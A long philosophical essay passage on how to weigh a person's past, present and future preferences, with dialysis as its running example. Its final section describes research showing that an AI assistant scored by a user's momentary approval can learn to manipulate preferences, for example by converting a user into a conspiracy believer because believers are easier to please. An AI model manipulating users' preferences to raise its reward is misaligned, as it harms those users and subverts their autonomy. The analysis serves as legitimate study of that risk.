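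Pettigrew accepts that past values sometimes count. His character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and made sacrifices for it, practising her instruments and studying hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics. Now, on the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She owes the place partly to the work she did for the sake of music.

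Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up much of her life to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope influence her decision about whether to go. Pettigrew argues that Blandine may likewise give some weight to what her earlier selves wanted, since she benefits from their efforts. One could object that Roshni's grandmother still held her wish when she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that each earlier Blandine also kept her values for as long as she existed. This answer assumes that a person is a series of selves, a view many philosophers reject.

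Even if the comparison works, it supports less than full temporal neutrality. Blandine's reason is something like gratitude, and it applies only to selves who made sacrifices. It would not oblige someone to honour a childhood ambition for which they had sacrificed nothing.

Pettigrew is also wary of a more popular example. Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion, becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. People who think he shouldn't call one may conclude that his past values outweigh his present ones. Pettigrew suggests that Bill's values have not changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident. Few people would object to her calling a priest. Dworkin and Dresser's disagreement about old directives raises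 the same issue about past values, but the patient in that case can't explain which kind of change she has undergone.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of a conflict between selves involves a promise. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young Russian count and socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. Pyotr has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants the land back. Years later, his father dies and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks her to cancel the document.

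Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because the person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. If a man makes his friend promise to wake him at six, he can later tell the friend not to bother. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the man Anna made the promise to, so he cannot release her from it, just as one parent cannot release a child from a promise made to the other parent.

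The example is confounded because the peasants benefit if Anna keeps her word. Suppose instead that young Pyotr is a reactionary who makes her promise never to let him give the land away, and that he becomes a socialist at fifty. Many readers would then want Anna to break her promise. If so, their verdict on the original story depends partly on which values they prefer, not only on the authority of the younger self.

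The case for honoring the young Pyotr's ideals also depends partly on the promise. He foresaw this change of mind and asked Anna to resist it, while most people who merely expect their values to change have made no such request. The story therefore supports holding a person to a commitment like Pyotr's more strongly than it supports a general rule that earlier ideals should win.

### Taking an average of one's selves

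Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide as if she were an organisation made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge for the moment, like a chief executive, but acts for all of them. For each way that things might turn out, she takes a weighted average of how much her various selves would value it. She then weights those averages by probability:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

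Here a is an option, s is a possible outcome, and P(s) is how likely s is if she chooses a. U₁ to Uₙ are the values that her selves at different times place on s. The α terms are weights that add up to 1 and may differ from one outcome to another.

Pettigrew's formula averages values but uses only the person's present probabilities, because these should already reflect what she has learned. If the woman used to think dialysis was agonising and has since found out that it isn't, she should use the new belief rather than average it with the old one.

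To see how the weights matter, take the quality-of-life ratings of 0.39 from healthy people and 0.56 from dialysis patients. Suppose that the woman's present self rates life on dialysis at 0.39 and that her self in two years would rate it at 0.56. Suppose also that she would live equally long with conservative management and that both selves would rate that life at 0.50. These are stipulations, since the original ratings came from different people and nobody measured the 0.50. If w is the weight of the later self, then:

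V(dialysis) = (1 − w) × 0.39 + w × 0.56 = 0.39 + 0.17w

V(conservative management) = (1 − w) × 0.50 + w × 0.50 = 0.50

Dialysis wins only if 0.17w exceeds 0.11, so w must be above about 0.65. If the two selves counted equally, dialysis would score 0.475 and lose, even though the later self prefers it.

The example assumes that the selves differ in their values, and that the present self's 0.39 is not just a forecast error.

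The result is also sensitive to the ratings. If both selves rated conservative management at 0.45, the later self would need a weight of only about 0.35. If they rated it at 0.55, she would need a weight of 0.94. A difference of 0.05 in a questionnaire rating could therefore affect the result more than an argument about how much the future should count.

The number of later selves also matters. If the woman counts one self for the present and one for each later year, and weights them equally, two later years are enough for dialysis to win, because they hold two-thirds of the total weight. If each year counts for only 70 per cent as much as the year before, she needs five later years. If each year counts for half as much as the year before, the later years never hold more than half the total weight, so dialysis never wins, however long she lives. These results assume that she would rate dialysis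 at 0.56 in every later year.

Averaging also requires ratings that mean the same thing to different selves. A scale from death at 0 to perfect health at 1 gives the ratings common endpoints, but they are comparable only if the gap between death and perfect health matters equally to each self. If the woman comes to love life more, a score of 0.56 may represent more value to her than it used to.

Another problem is that the formula's answer can depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. Pettigrew shows this with a man deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every stage of his life, he would rate being her parent at 2 and remaining childless at 1, so adoption seems better. But his feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted daughter would change as he learned which she was. When Pettigrew treats those possibilities as separate outcomes and gives all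 the man's selves equal weight, the value of adopting falls to 0, below that of remaining childless.

Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. For the woman, "life on dialysis" is probably too coarse a description, because she may come to care about things she would not think to list today, such as who sits next to her at the clinic.

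### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew finds few strict rules for setting the weights, and says those are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. These connections include shared values, shared memories and beliefs (which usually become fewer over time), and benefiting from another self's sacrifices, as Blandine did.

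Pettigrew argues that giving every self equal weight, though it might seem fairer, would make it too easy to abandon one's values. Someone who could either reduce the oppression in her society or learn to approve of it would have to choose approval if that raised her later ratings enough. Pettigrew finds that intolerable. Even in harmless cases, he thinks a person who drops her convictions because other convictions would be easier to satisfy has sold out. Someone who had to count every self equally might also feel alienated from her own decisions.

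Giving less weight to selves with unfamiliar values avoids this, but it can mean discounting a later self's objection because it is strong. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but expects that by the time he retires, he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. The more strongly the older Fernando would object, the further his values would be from his present ones, and the less weight he would get. Pettigrew regards this as an advantage because it stops an extreme later self from taking over the decision, but it seems unfair to the older Fernando, who will have to live on the pension.

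Such weights favour the present self twice, since she has her own share and also sets the standard for her other selves' shares. In the dialysis example, the later self needs nearly two-thirds of the weight to win, but Pettigrew's approach gives her less weight because she disagrees with the present self. The woman may be entitled to weigh her selves this way when deciding about her own life. Anyone deciding on her behalf would need a further reason to adopt her present self's view of how much her later selves should count.

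### Choosing an experience one cannot foresee

Those calculations assume that the woman can predict how her later self would rate dialysis. L. A. Paul, whose idea Walsh applied to dementia, argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot make such predictions about major choices. Her standard example is having a first child. Someone who tries to decide by imagining life as a parent lacks the information she needs. Even if she knew what she would come to value, she would still have to decide whether to use those values or her current ones.

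Paul does not think statistics about other parents solve the problem. They aren't detailed enough to predict how this particular person would respond, and Paul thinks choosing by them alone would not be authentic, because the person would not be deciding from her own understanding of her future. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and whom one would become.

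Pettigrew replies that people can treat their own future values like any other uncertain fact. Suppose the woman learns that 80 per cent of patients much like her come to rate dialysis at 0.65 and the other 20 per cent at 0.20. Her expected later rating is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.56. She can use that figure even if she can't imagine a dialysis session. Pettigrew concedes that sparse statistics don't justify a precise estimate, so the patients in the sample need to resemble her.

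This is a good answer to the claim that the woman cannot estimate her later values at all. People regularly avoid things they cannot imagine, because others have told them how bad those things are. It does less to answer Paul's worry about authenticity, but it is hard to see why a choice informed by other patients' experience should be less the woman's own than one based on a vivid but mistaken picture of a clinic. Paul's proposal also seems ill suited to this case, because the woman may want to know whether she would find dialysis worthwhile without having any interest in discovering what it is like.

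### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle a decision by predicting that they will be glad of it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a sensible example of this reasoning. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. By "glad" she means that one prefers, all things considered, what one did to what one would otherwise have done, not that one feels cheerful.

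The same reasoning can go wrong. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby, and she knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl's later gladness would be perfectly reasonable but that she should still wait, because her life would go much better if she became a mother later.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, someone who reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse informed and no worse a judge, should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, since beliefs are meant to be true and the truth about a given matter does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, partly because people come to love particular individuals. The mother has a child she loves and the girl does not, so a preference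 that is reasonable for the mother can be unreasonable for the girl.

The girl's argument supports both choices, because if she waits and has a different child at twenty-five, she will be glad of that as well. Harman agrees that this reveals a mistake but thinks this simpler diagnosis does not fully explain it. The girl could argue more modestly that having a baby now is reasonable because she will be glad of it, and that waiting is reasonable for the same reason. Those conclusions don't contradict each other, yet Harman still thinks the first is false.

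Harman treats later gladness as evidence that a choice is a good one, though other facts can defeat that evidence. Gladness is poor evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information or comes from love for someone the choice brings into the person's life. It is also poor evidence if the person would be glad only because she could no longer identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

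If the woman would later be glad of dialysis because most days turn out to be bearable, her gladness is evidence about what dialysis is like. If she would be glad because she had fallen in love with another patient, her gladness would be much weaker evidence about whether to start. By contrast, she already loves her granddaughter and can take that into account today.

### When the choice creates the preference

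Pettigrew thinks Harman is too generous to reasoning from future gladness, because he argues that gladness involves the wrong comparison. A person who is glad of her choice judges both lives by the values she ended up with. His formula instead rates each life by the values she would have if she lived it, then compares the two ratings.

He illustrates this with an imaginary restaurant that has two menus. The first is a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second is a pill that makes him hate both, but chocolate slightly less, followed by the chocolate. After the first menu the diner will wish he had the other dessert, and after the second he will be glad he didn't get the sorbet. The diner should still obviously choose the first menu, because it gives him a dessert he loves.

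Contentment among dialysis patients is therefore only half the evidence the woman needs. She also needs to know how people who choose conservative management later rate their lives by the values they hold then, because they may be glad of their choice too.

Harman and Pettigrew disagree partly because they view value differently. Harman thinks some outcomes are better than others in ways that a person should care about, so being glad of an outcome can be a sign that it is better. Pettigrew's theory starts from the values that each self happens to have, which makes Harman's example of Mary difficult for it. Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she could not bear to wish it away. If love raised her later rating of that life high enough, Pettigrew's formula could recommend having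 the child. Pettigrew could give the later Mary less weight because her values had moved so far, but Harman would say that the present Mary already knows, without any weights, that she should not have another child.

The problem is more serious when one person chooses for another. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, repeats a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father correctly predicted his son's gratitude, he was obviously not justified. Howard argues that predicted gratitude is not enough because it reflects only the future that the action would produce. Anyone deciding for someone else should also ask how that person would feel in each of the other relevant futures. A son with healthy legs would presumably be glad that his father had left them alone.

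Howard and Harman disagree about a harder case, in which hearing parents decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf, and concludes that the parents should choose the implant even though they would later be glad to have a deaf child if they declined it. Howard rejects that assumption and thinks that declining the implant may be right. But both agree that predicted gladness about one option is not enough to decide which option is right.

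Later approval is weaker still as a defence of influence. A nudge presents options in a way that steers people without forbidding anything. One test of its legitimacy is whether the person approves of it afterwards. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's 2019 objection that if the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, she may approve only because of that change.

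Asking people which of their preferences they would rather have does not always help either. *Humans are not agents*, a short forum post, describes a hypothetical person who does not want to live past a hundred but who, every year, wants to live until the next. Two philosophers can advise the person on this conflict, and the person will permanently adopt the view of whichever one they meet first. An AI system arranges the meetings, so it determines the person's considered view and cannot simply defer to it.

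The choice can determine whether a later self exists at all. If the woman refuses dialysis and dies, no later self will be glad or sorry. Howard advises considering every relevant future, but he does not say how to count one in which she has no attitudes. Pettigrew assumes that every outcome contains the same number of selves, which he lists among the simplifications that a complete account would have to remove.

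How one fills this gap can decide the case. Suppose now that the woman rates an early death at 0.50 on her own scale, not the health scale, which sets death at 0 by definition. If only the selves who exist in each outcome count, refusing dialysis scores 0.50, and the later self again needs a weight above 0.65 for dialysis to score higher. If the missing later self keeps her weight w and her rating counts as 0, refusing dialysis scores only 0.50 × (1 − w), and a weight of about 0.16 is enough.

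If only existing selves count, only the woman alive now judges how good or bad death would be. Scoring the missing self at 0 treats that self's absence as the worst outcome on the scale, which is close to assuming that the woman is wrong to prefer death. Her present and predicted values together do not determine which calculation is right.

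## Which changes of preference deserve weight

Even if a woman's later preference for life on dialysis can give her a reason to start treatment today, it would be odd to give equal weight to every preference she might come to hold. She might come to prefer dialysis because she has found that she manages it well, or because she no longer believes that anything better is available to her.

### Sour grapes

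In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. In the early 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they think they can have. His essay *Sour grapes* (online 2010) argues against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how far people get what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify withholding them. Likewise, a hospital that offers dialysis only at its clinic could not defend this by saying its patients have stopped asking for treatment at home.

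Elster did not object when people who know that an option is closed deliberately cultivate a taste for one that is open, which he called character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox differs from these people because his preference depends on his not knowing where it came from. If he realised that he had called the grapes sour because they were out of reach, he could no longer give their sourness as his reason. A runner who takes up painting because her knees have failed can admit why she started and carry on painting. Conscious choice alone can't explain the difference, because people seldom choose to be hungry or sleepy, and those desires don't threaten anyone's autonomy.

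The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who have been poor for so long that they expect very little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone hungry, homeless and ill can be happy if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". One of his examples comes from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that allocated health care according to how satisfied people were with their health would have treated the men first.

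The philosopher Martha Nussbaum identifies adaptive preferences by their content. She lists central capabilities, which are opportunities, such as bodily health, that everyone needs for a flourishing life. If people have grown used to doing without one of these and say they don't want it, she does not count that preference when deciding what society owes them. This may be circular, because the list is supposed to rest on the agreement of people with reliable preferences, and their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on the list. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences*, suggests discounting someone's rejection of an opportunity only if they never had that opportunity.

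Begon also distinguishes whether a preference is a good guide to what would benefit a person from whether it is a good guide to what she is entitled to. A widow who feeds her children first may be rational, since she may care more about them than about herself or need them to look after her later. Her contentment could then be a fair guide to her interests, but it would not reduce her claim to food and medical care. An assistant advising a woman about dialysis is mostly concerned with her interests, while a government deciding whether to pay for home dialysis has to consider what patients are entitled to.

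It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. LibreTexts describes a British study in which past deprivation strongly influenced which sixteen-year-olds chose to stay in full-time education. But it also quotes a researcher in development studies who found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

### How patients adapt

Earlier studies of dialysis and disability used ratings to measure how much patients adapt, but ratings can't show how they adapt. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) separated adaptation into its elements in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*. In *Adaptation and illness severity*, Jølstad (2023) lists eight forms of adaptation from that paper. Some give the patient a better basis for judging her life, and others give her a worse one.

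| Form of adaptation | Example | Is the later judgement better informed? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning skills | A dialysis patient becomes good at planning meals and journeys around her sessions | Yes, she knows what she can do |
| Changing activities | A cyclist who becomes paraplegic takes up wheelchair exercise | Yes, she has found another way to reach the same goal |
| Changing goals | A patient cares less about her career and more about her friends | Neither better nor worse, because her values have changed |
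| Redefining health | A patient considers herself healthy as long as she can live independently | It depends on whether this is an insight or a lower standard |
| Becoming more stoical | A patient lets her happiness depend only on what she can achieve | Not about the illness, though she feels better |
| Lowering expectations | A patient assumes she will never travel again | No, if she could in fact travel |
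| Forgetting full health | A patient no longer remembers what it was like not to be tired | No, at least for comparing illness with health |
| Denial | A patient won't admit how little she can do | No |

Jølstad says that Menzel and colleagues, when allocating resources, would mainly discount changes of preference that come from denial, forgetting what full health is like, or lowered expectations. Forgetting is probably not the main reason for dialysis patients' good moods, since the patients Riis and colleagues studied seemed, if anything, to exaggerate the benefits of health.

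Jølstad replies that even the worse forms of adaptation do some good, because they reduce suffering. Someone poor and happy is better off than someone poor and miserable, however the happiness came about. This is convincing as a claim about feelings, but feeling better does not make the person's judgement more reliable. A doctor might reasonably leave a patient's comforting denial unchallenged and still not pass on that patient's opinion of dialysis to the next patient.

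Changed goals are harder to assess because there is no mistake to correct. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from an earlier point of view and good for her from a later one. Suppose a keen climber loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess. A life of chess would have been a poor exchange for climbing before her injury, but it may be good for her once she has changed. Her new preference deserves respect when others decide how to treat her now, but it does not show that she was wrong to value climbing.

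### When outsiders disbelieve satisfied people

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that outsiders are too quick to explain away what disabled people say about their lives. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning*, quotes her point that most people today think it is common sense that being disabled is less good than not being disabled, but that most people in the 1950s thought the same about being gay. The feeling that something is obvious is therefore weak evidence that a satisfied wheelchair user is deceiving herself.

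Barnes defends the mere-difference view, on which being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that the view cannot explain why it is wrong to cause disability. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they misunderstand the view and neglect the special difficulties of knowing what disability is like. One can take disabled people's reports seriously without settling this dispute, because a patient may be right that her life is good even if it would have been better without the illness.

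Barnes also objects that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences would have to treat disabled people's satisfaction as unreliable if they lack a central capability. Nothing they said could then count against Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Begon replies that most disabled people do have these capabilities, or would have them if society were less biased against them. For example, Barnes quotes a deaf and blind writer who describes a world built from touch, and Begon counts this as using the senses. But Begon thinks conditions such as chronic pain do remove central capabilities.

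Barnes proposes distrusting preferences that come from social wrongs, such as captivity, but trusting those that come from intrinsic features of a person, and she counts disability among these features. One person can have both kinds of preference. A deaf man may be glad to be deaf and also have stopped hoping for a job because employers kept turning him away. His contentment with deafness and his resignation about work need to be assessed separately.

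Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. The philosopher Serene Khader warns them against mistaking a lack of options for a psychological problem, overlooking a trade-off, or failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. For example, a patient who turns down a transplant may seem resigned to dialysis when she actually can't afford the time off work or doesn't want her son to give her a kidney.

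Healthy people's preferences also reflect their circumstances. A woman who dreads dialysis has never lived with it, so Begon's demand for experience could be used to discount her preference too. People who became ill as adults have lived both ways, which is a good reason to listen to them. But people who have experienced both can still disagree, since former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did.

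### Whether patients or the public should rate health

Health services face a practical version of this problem when they compare treatments. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies years of life by their quality on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). The ratings can come from patients with a condition or from members of the public who imagine it from a description.

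The ratings from Sackett and Torrance's dialysis study show why the choice matters. Five extra years on dialysis are worth 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 QALYs by the patients' rating, but 5 × 0.39 = 1.95 by healthy people's. If a transplant gave someone five years of full health instead of five years on dialysis, the gain would be 5 × (1 − 0.56) = 2.2 QALYs by the patients' rating and 5 × (1 − 0.39) = 3.05 by healthy people's. Patients' higher ratings therefore make keeping people alive on dialysis look more valuable and curing them look less valuable.

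*Whom should we ask* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews the arguments in 82 articles. It reports that England's health technology agency recommended in its 2013 guide that the public rate health conditions, while the Swedish agency preferred ratings by people with the condition.

The main argument for relying on patients is that they know what the condition is like. The public has only a short description, tends to focus on what is wrong and overlooks adaptation. Healthy people can also miss important differences between conditions. Being paralysed on one side may seem to them about as bad with or without the loss of speech, but patients with either condition see a large difference.

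Supporters of public ratings reply that patients' judgments are distorted too, for example by denial or by forgetting what full health allows. They add that a happy slave still has an interest in freedom. Another argument is that taxpayers should decide how to value health care because they fund it. Helgesson and colleagues consider this irrelevant to accuracy, because the right to decide how to spend money does not make someone a good judge of what an illness is like. They also consider arguments that one set of ratings would benefit patients irrelevant to accuracy.

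Some people also worry that patients will exaggerate to get more resources. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients tend to rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens their case for treatments that would improve it. This answer is incomplete, because high ratings also strengthen the case for treatments that keep those patients alive, as the dialysis figures show. But it counts against the suspicion that patients understate their quality of life.

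Helgesson and colleagues conclude that experience is the more accurate source overall, mainly because people who have a condition know more about it, but they call their case inconclusive. The conclusion also depends on what a health state includes. Patients are the obvious judges if it is just what living with the condition feels like, but if it includes lost opportunities, they may fail to notice some of what they have lost.

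Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, defend public ratings on this ground. Their example is a patient who stays continent with enemas and perhaps a special diet. However content he is, he spends time on this that healthy people can use for something else. They also argue that patients' ratings are unstable, because someone who has adapted to an apparently incurable condition may rate it lower once a cure becomes available. The contrast between permanent and reversible colostomies is consistent with this argument.

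These are good reasons to ask patients for more than a single number, but weaker reasons to prefer the public's guesses, because an enema takes the same time whoever rates it and researchers can measure that time. Menzel and colleagues recommend against using either perspective alone. They think that even if the public has the final say, it must first understand how patients adapt. Jølstad adds that ignoring adaptation is unfair to people with illnesses that are hard to adapt to, such as depression and chronic pain, because it makes their conditions look less severe relative to others than they are.

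The taxpayers' argument does not apply to advising one woman about her own treatment. She needs to know what dialysis is like for patients, including what they have given up and how they came to terms with it. An average rating from people who have never had dialysis would mostly reflect fears she already has.

### Five tests of a legitimate change

The simplest test is whether the person's preference changed because they became better informed. This explains why a woman's preference deserves more weight after she learns that she can have dialysis at home. But preferences can also change in unobjectionable ways without the person learning any relevant facts, for example when someone comes to love a grandchild. True information can also make a judgement worse. A man who reads about every possible complication of an operation, but not how rare each one is, may refuse it out of needless fear.

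Others would ask whether the person accepts her new preference on reflection. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Colburn discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient desires. If she reflects, she will side with obedience because her upbringing shaped the standards she reflects with, even though her reluctance seems more truly her own.

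Requiring the earlier self's approval would not help this woman either. If she left the marriage and began to make her own decisions, her earlier, obedient self would condemn the change. Earlier approval is more useful when someone foresees a change and seeks it, as people do when they see a therapist to become less anxious. But most people do not foresee the changes that illness will bring.

As with nudges, one objection to relying on the later self's approval is that the change itself may have produced it. Colburn gives the example of a person brainwashed into joining a cult, who rapturously describes seeing the light. Her enthusiasm shows that the brainwashing worked, but not that it was legitimate.

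The cult example suggests looking at how the change came about. Colburn argues that people are not deciding for themselves if their preferences have a covert explanation, meaning one that holds only while they are unaware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. The audience will want ice cream and assume that they want it for its taste. If they find out about the frames, they may reject the desire or find their own reasons for it, but the frames will no longer be the whole explanation. The fox's preference also fails this test, although nobody manipulated him.

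However, an influence can be open and still objectionable. If a patient accepts dialysis because her relatives tell her every day that refusing it is selfish, she may know exactly why she gave in. Colburn claims only that deciding independently requires freedom from covert influence, and leaves open whether that freedom is enough.

Each test has exceptions, so they work better together, and they are more useful for finding faults than for proving that a change is sound. Suppose the woman agrees to try dialysis for three months and then wants to continue. If she can explain what she has learned, stands by her choice on reflection, wanted the trial in order to find out, and has not been pressured or misled, it would be hard to fault her new preference. If she says only that there is no point in hoping for anything else, her doctors should check whether that is true.

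The tests can also give different results. If the woman used to value independence above everything and now cares most about her granddaughter, the change may pass the tests of reflection and process but fail those of information and her earlier self's approval. This mixed result is no reason to dismiss what she wants now. But before she changes, a prediction that she will is alone a weak reason to override her, because it does not show that she is making a mistake.

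### Asking the same moral question repeatedly

These tests apply only if someone has changed her mind, but a different answer may just be an inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters for AI systems that learn from people's choices. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description covered eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

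Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not remember them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

When a pair was repeated, participants departed from their own more common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the characteristics were evenly divided. These rates combine repeats within a single session of about 22 minutes with repeats days apart, so they don't show how much people changed from one day to another. If nobody's views changed, these rates would roughly equal the error rate per answer in the noise model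 for treatment wishes. That model's 10 per cent rate is within this range, although choosing between strangers is different from choosing one's own care.

There was some sign of real change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, and the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split participants at the median on how consistently they answered repeated pairs and on how much their models agreed from session to session. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. A median split always labels about half of the participants unstable on each measure, so these numbers don't show how common instability is.

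AI models trained on the choices predicted unstable people less accurately. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. With GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group. A current model might do better, but no model can predict random answers. If someone departs from her settled view at random 20 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts that view will still get 20 per cent of her answers wrong.

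But as with treatment wishes, random answers alone would not produce more errors over time. For people who were unstable on both measures, the neural network made more errors as the number of questions since its training grew. This increase was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. This suggests that some of these people had begun to decide differently, though they may have done so because they were tired or bored, not because they had become wiser.

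The more consistent participants changed too, relying increasingly on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. An AI system should learn from their later answers if they were working out what they really thought, but their earlier answers are a better guide if they were taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. But people's accounts of their reasons may be inaccurate. When the researchers asked those who finished all five sessions how much each characteristic had influenced them, the most consistent people tended to name more characteristics than their choices reflected.

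## What an AI would do under eight rules for changing preferences

Keswani and colleagues only had to predict people's choices, but an assistant that someone talks to every day can also change them. It affects what she reads, what she worries about and what she gets used to. If its designers score it by how well it satisfies her preferences, it can score well by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide.

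Carroll and colleagues used a mathematical model of changing preferences to compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should satisfy. They found that every rule either risks rewarding the AI for influencing people in ways they may have good reason to reject, or is so restrictive that the AI can often do nothing useful.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

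Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant not to help her get unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

AI researchers often describe an assistant's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. With only one reward function, designers have to choose between the Alice who made the request and the Alice who wants to cancel it. Carroll and colleagues instead give her a separate reward function for each state of mind she could be in. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has these parts:

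- s is the state of the world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- θ is her state of mind, such as worrying about her health or craving a burger.
- a is the assistant's action, such as ordering a salad or soothing her worries.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to world s′ and state of mind θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that Alice would give this step if she were in state of mind θ.
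- H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up the scores.

The assistant can change Alice because θ′ depends partly on a. Her reward functions can also score moments when she is in a different state of mind. For example, while she is worried about her health, she can give a low score to eating fast food on an evening when she will be craving it. If one policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, the assistant can follow that policy. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

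A state of mind in this model includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so when θ changes, Alice may have corrected a forecast error, changed her values or become hungry. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from her at that moment, and they doubt that any such method could separate these causes cleanly. This is realistic about what an AI can learn, but it leaves out some of the information people would use to judge whether a change deserves weight.

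### Why an AI would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories or want to see them. At each step, his AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which keeps him a non-believer or makes him one again. The scores of −100 and +100 for showing the content come from the paper's discussion of Bob, and the scores for doing nothing come from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical.

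| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Non-believer | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose designers score the AI by how Bob feels about each step as it happens. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because he is still a non-believer when he sees it. After that he is a believer, so each later video scores 100. Over H steps, showing him a conspiracy video every time scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while doing nothing scores 10 × H.

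| Steps | Do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI does best by leaving Bob alone if it plans one or two steps ahead, and by converting him to conspiracy theories if it plans three or more. It can learn to spread them without being programmed to, by finding in training that believers are easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind, no randomness and no way back from the second state to the first. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then inducing the change is the best policy over a long enough horizon, because the loss from bringing it about is fixed while the gain keeps growing.

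The result for Bob depends on counting a believer's point the same as a non-believer's. If all the believer's scores were half as large, the AI would need four steps to make converting him worthwhile. If they were a tenth as large, it would never be worthwhile. Rescaling the scores therefore changes the result without changing what either version of Bob prefers, and Pettigrew's weighted average has the same problem.

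A defender of scoring by present feelings might object to the scores in the example. If Bob really minded becoming a believer, he would give the first video a score far enough below −100 to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could raise his scores in response, and the non-believer could lower his again, without end. The two Bobs would be choosing their scores strategically, so the scores would no longer measure how much they cared.

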